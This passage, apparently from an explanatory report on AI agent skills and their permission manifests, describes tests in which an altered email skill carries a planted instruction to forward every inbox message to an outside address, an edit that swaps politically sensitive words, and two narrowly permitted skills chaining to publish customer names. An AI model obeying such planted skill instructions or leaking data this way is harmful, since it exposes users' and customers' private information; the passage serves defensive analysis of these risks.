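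Some hosts can run a skill in a separate context window, which keeps its full instructions out of the main conversation. The standard doesn't require hosts to support this, and the skill's result still comes back as text.

### When the permitted action is the harmful one

Permissions limit which kinds of action a skill can take, but an agent can still do harm with a permitted action. In one of Pan and colleagues' tests, an altered email skill included an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. The manifest allowed this because the skill's job was to send email. In another test, the attack replaced politically sensitive words in a document, which required only the same read and write access as any other edit.

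Finer permissions would prevent the first attack. The manifest could list the addresses the skill may write to, or the websites it may contact. These lists would not prevent the skill from sending the wrong attachment to an approved recipient, and no list of addresses would stop the second attack. Permission checks also would not detect the decimal comma step in monthly-report.

The formal proposal in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* also ignores the content of requests. The paper calculates that a manipulated model can leak at most log2(|*D*| + 1) bits with each request, which is 2 bits for a skill with three permissions. This limit counts only which permission the model chooses to use, but a single permitted email can contain an entire customer list.

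### Two narrow permissions, one leak

Just as two helpful skills can lower an agent's score together, two skills with narrow permissions can leak data that neither could leak alone. Monthly-report can read the exports but has no network access. Post-report can publish files but can't open the exports. Suppose a revision of monthly-report adds a list of the ten largest orders, with the customers' names:

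1. Monthly-report reads the export and saves the report, names included.
2. The user asks the agent to publish the report.
3. Post-report reads the file and puts it on the public website.

Every step is within its skill's manifest, and nobody has attacked anything. The data has travelled like this:

exports → monthly-report → reports folder → post-report → website

Separate sandboxes would not prevent the leak, because both skills need access to the reports folder. Even without a shared folder, the agent could read the names from one skill's output and pass them to the other.

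A program could search the manifests for such chains. With 40 skills, it could quickly check all 40 × 39 = 1,560 ways for one skill to pass data to another, not counting longer chains. But many of these chains are useful. The company may have installed both skills to publish sales totals, and the manifests don't show whether a report contains totals or names.

The alternative is to track the data. The host could mark the export as confidential, apply the same mark to everything derived from it, and stop marked files from leaving. This is difficult once a model has read the export, because anything it writes afterwards might contain a customer's name. To be safe, the host would have to mark all of it, and the agent could then publish nothing for the rest of the session without approval. SkillFortify's results are not very encouraging either, since its data-flow check found no malicious skill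 that simple pattern matching had missed. However, that test examined skills one at a time, so it provides little evidence about pairs.

For now, the most practical protection is probably to show a person the file and have them approve each publication. Someone asked only whether post-report may use the network would not see the ten names.
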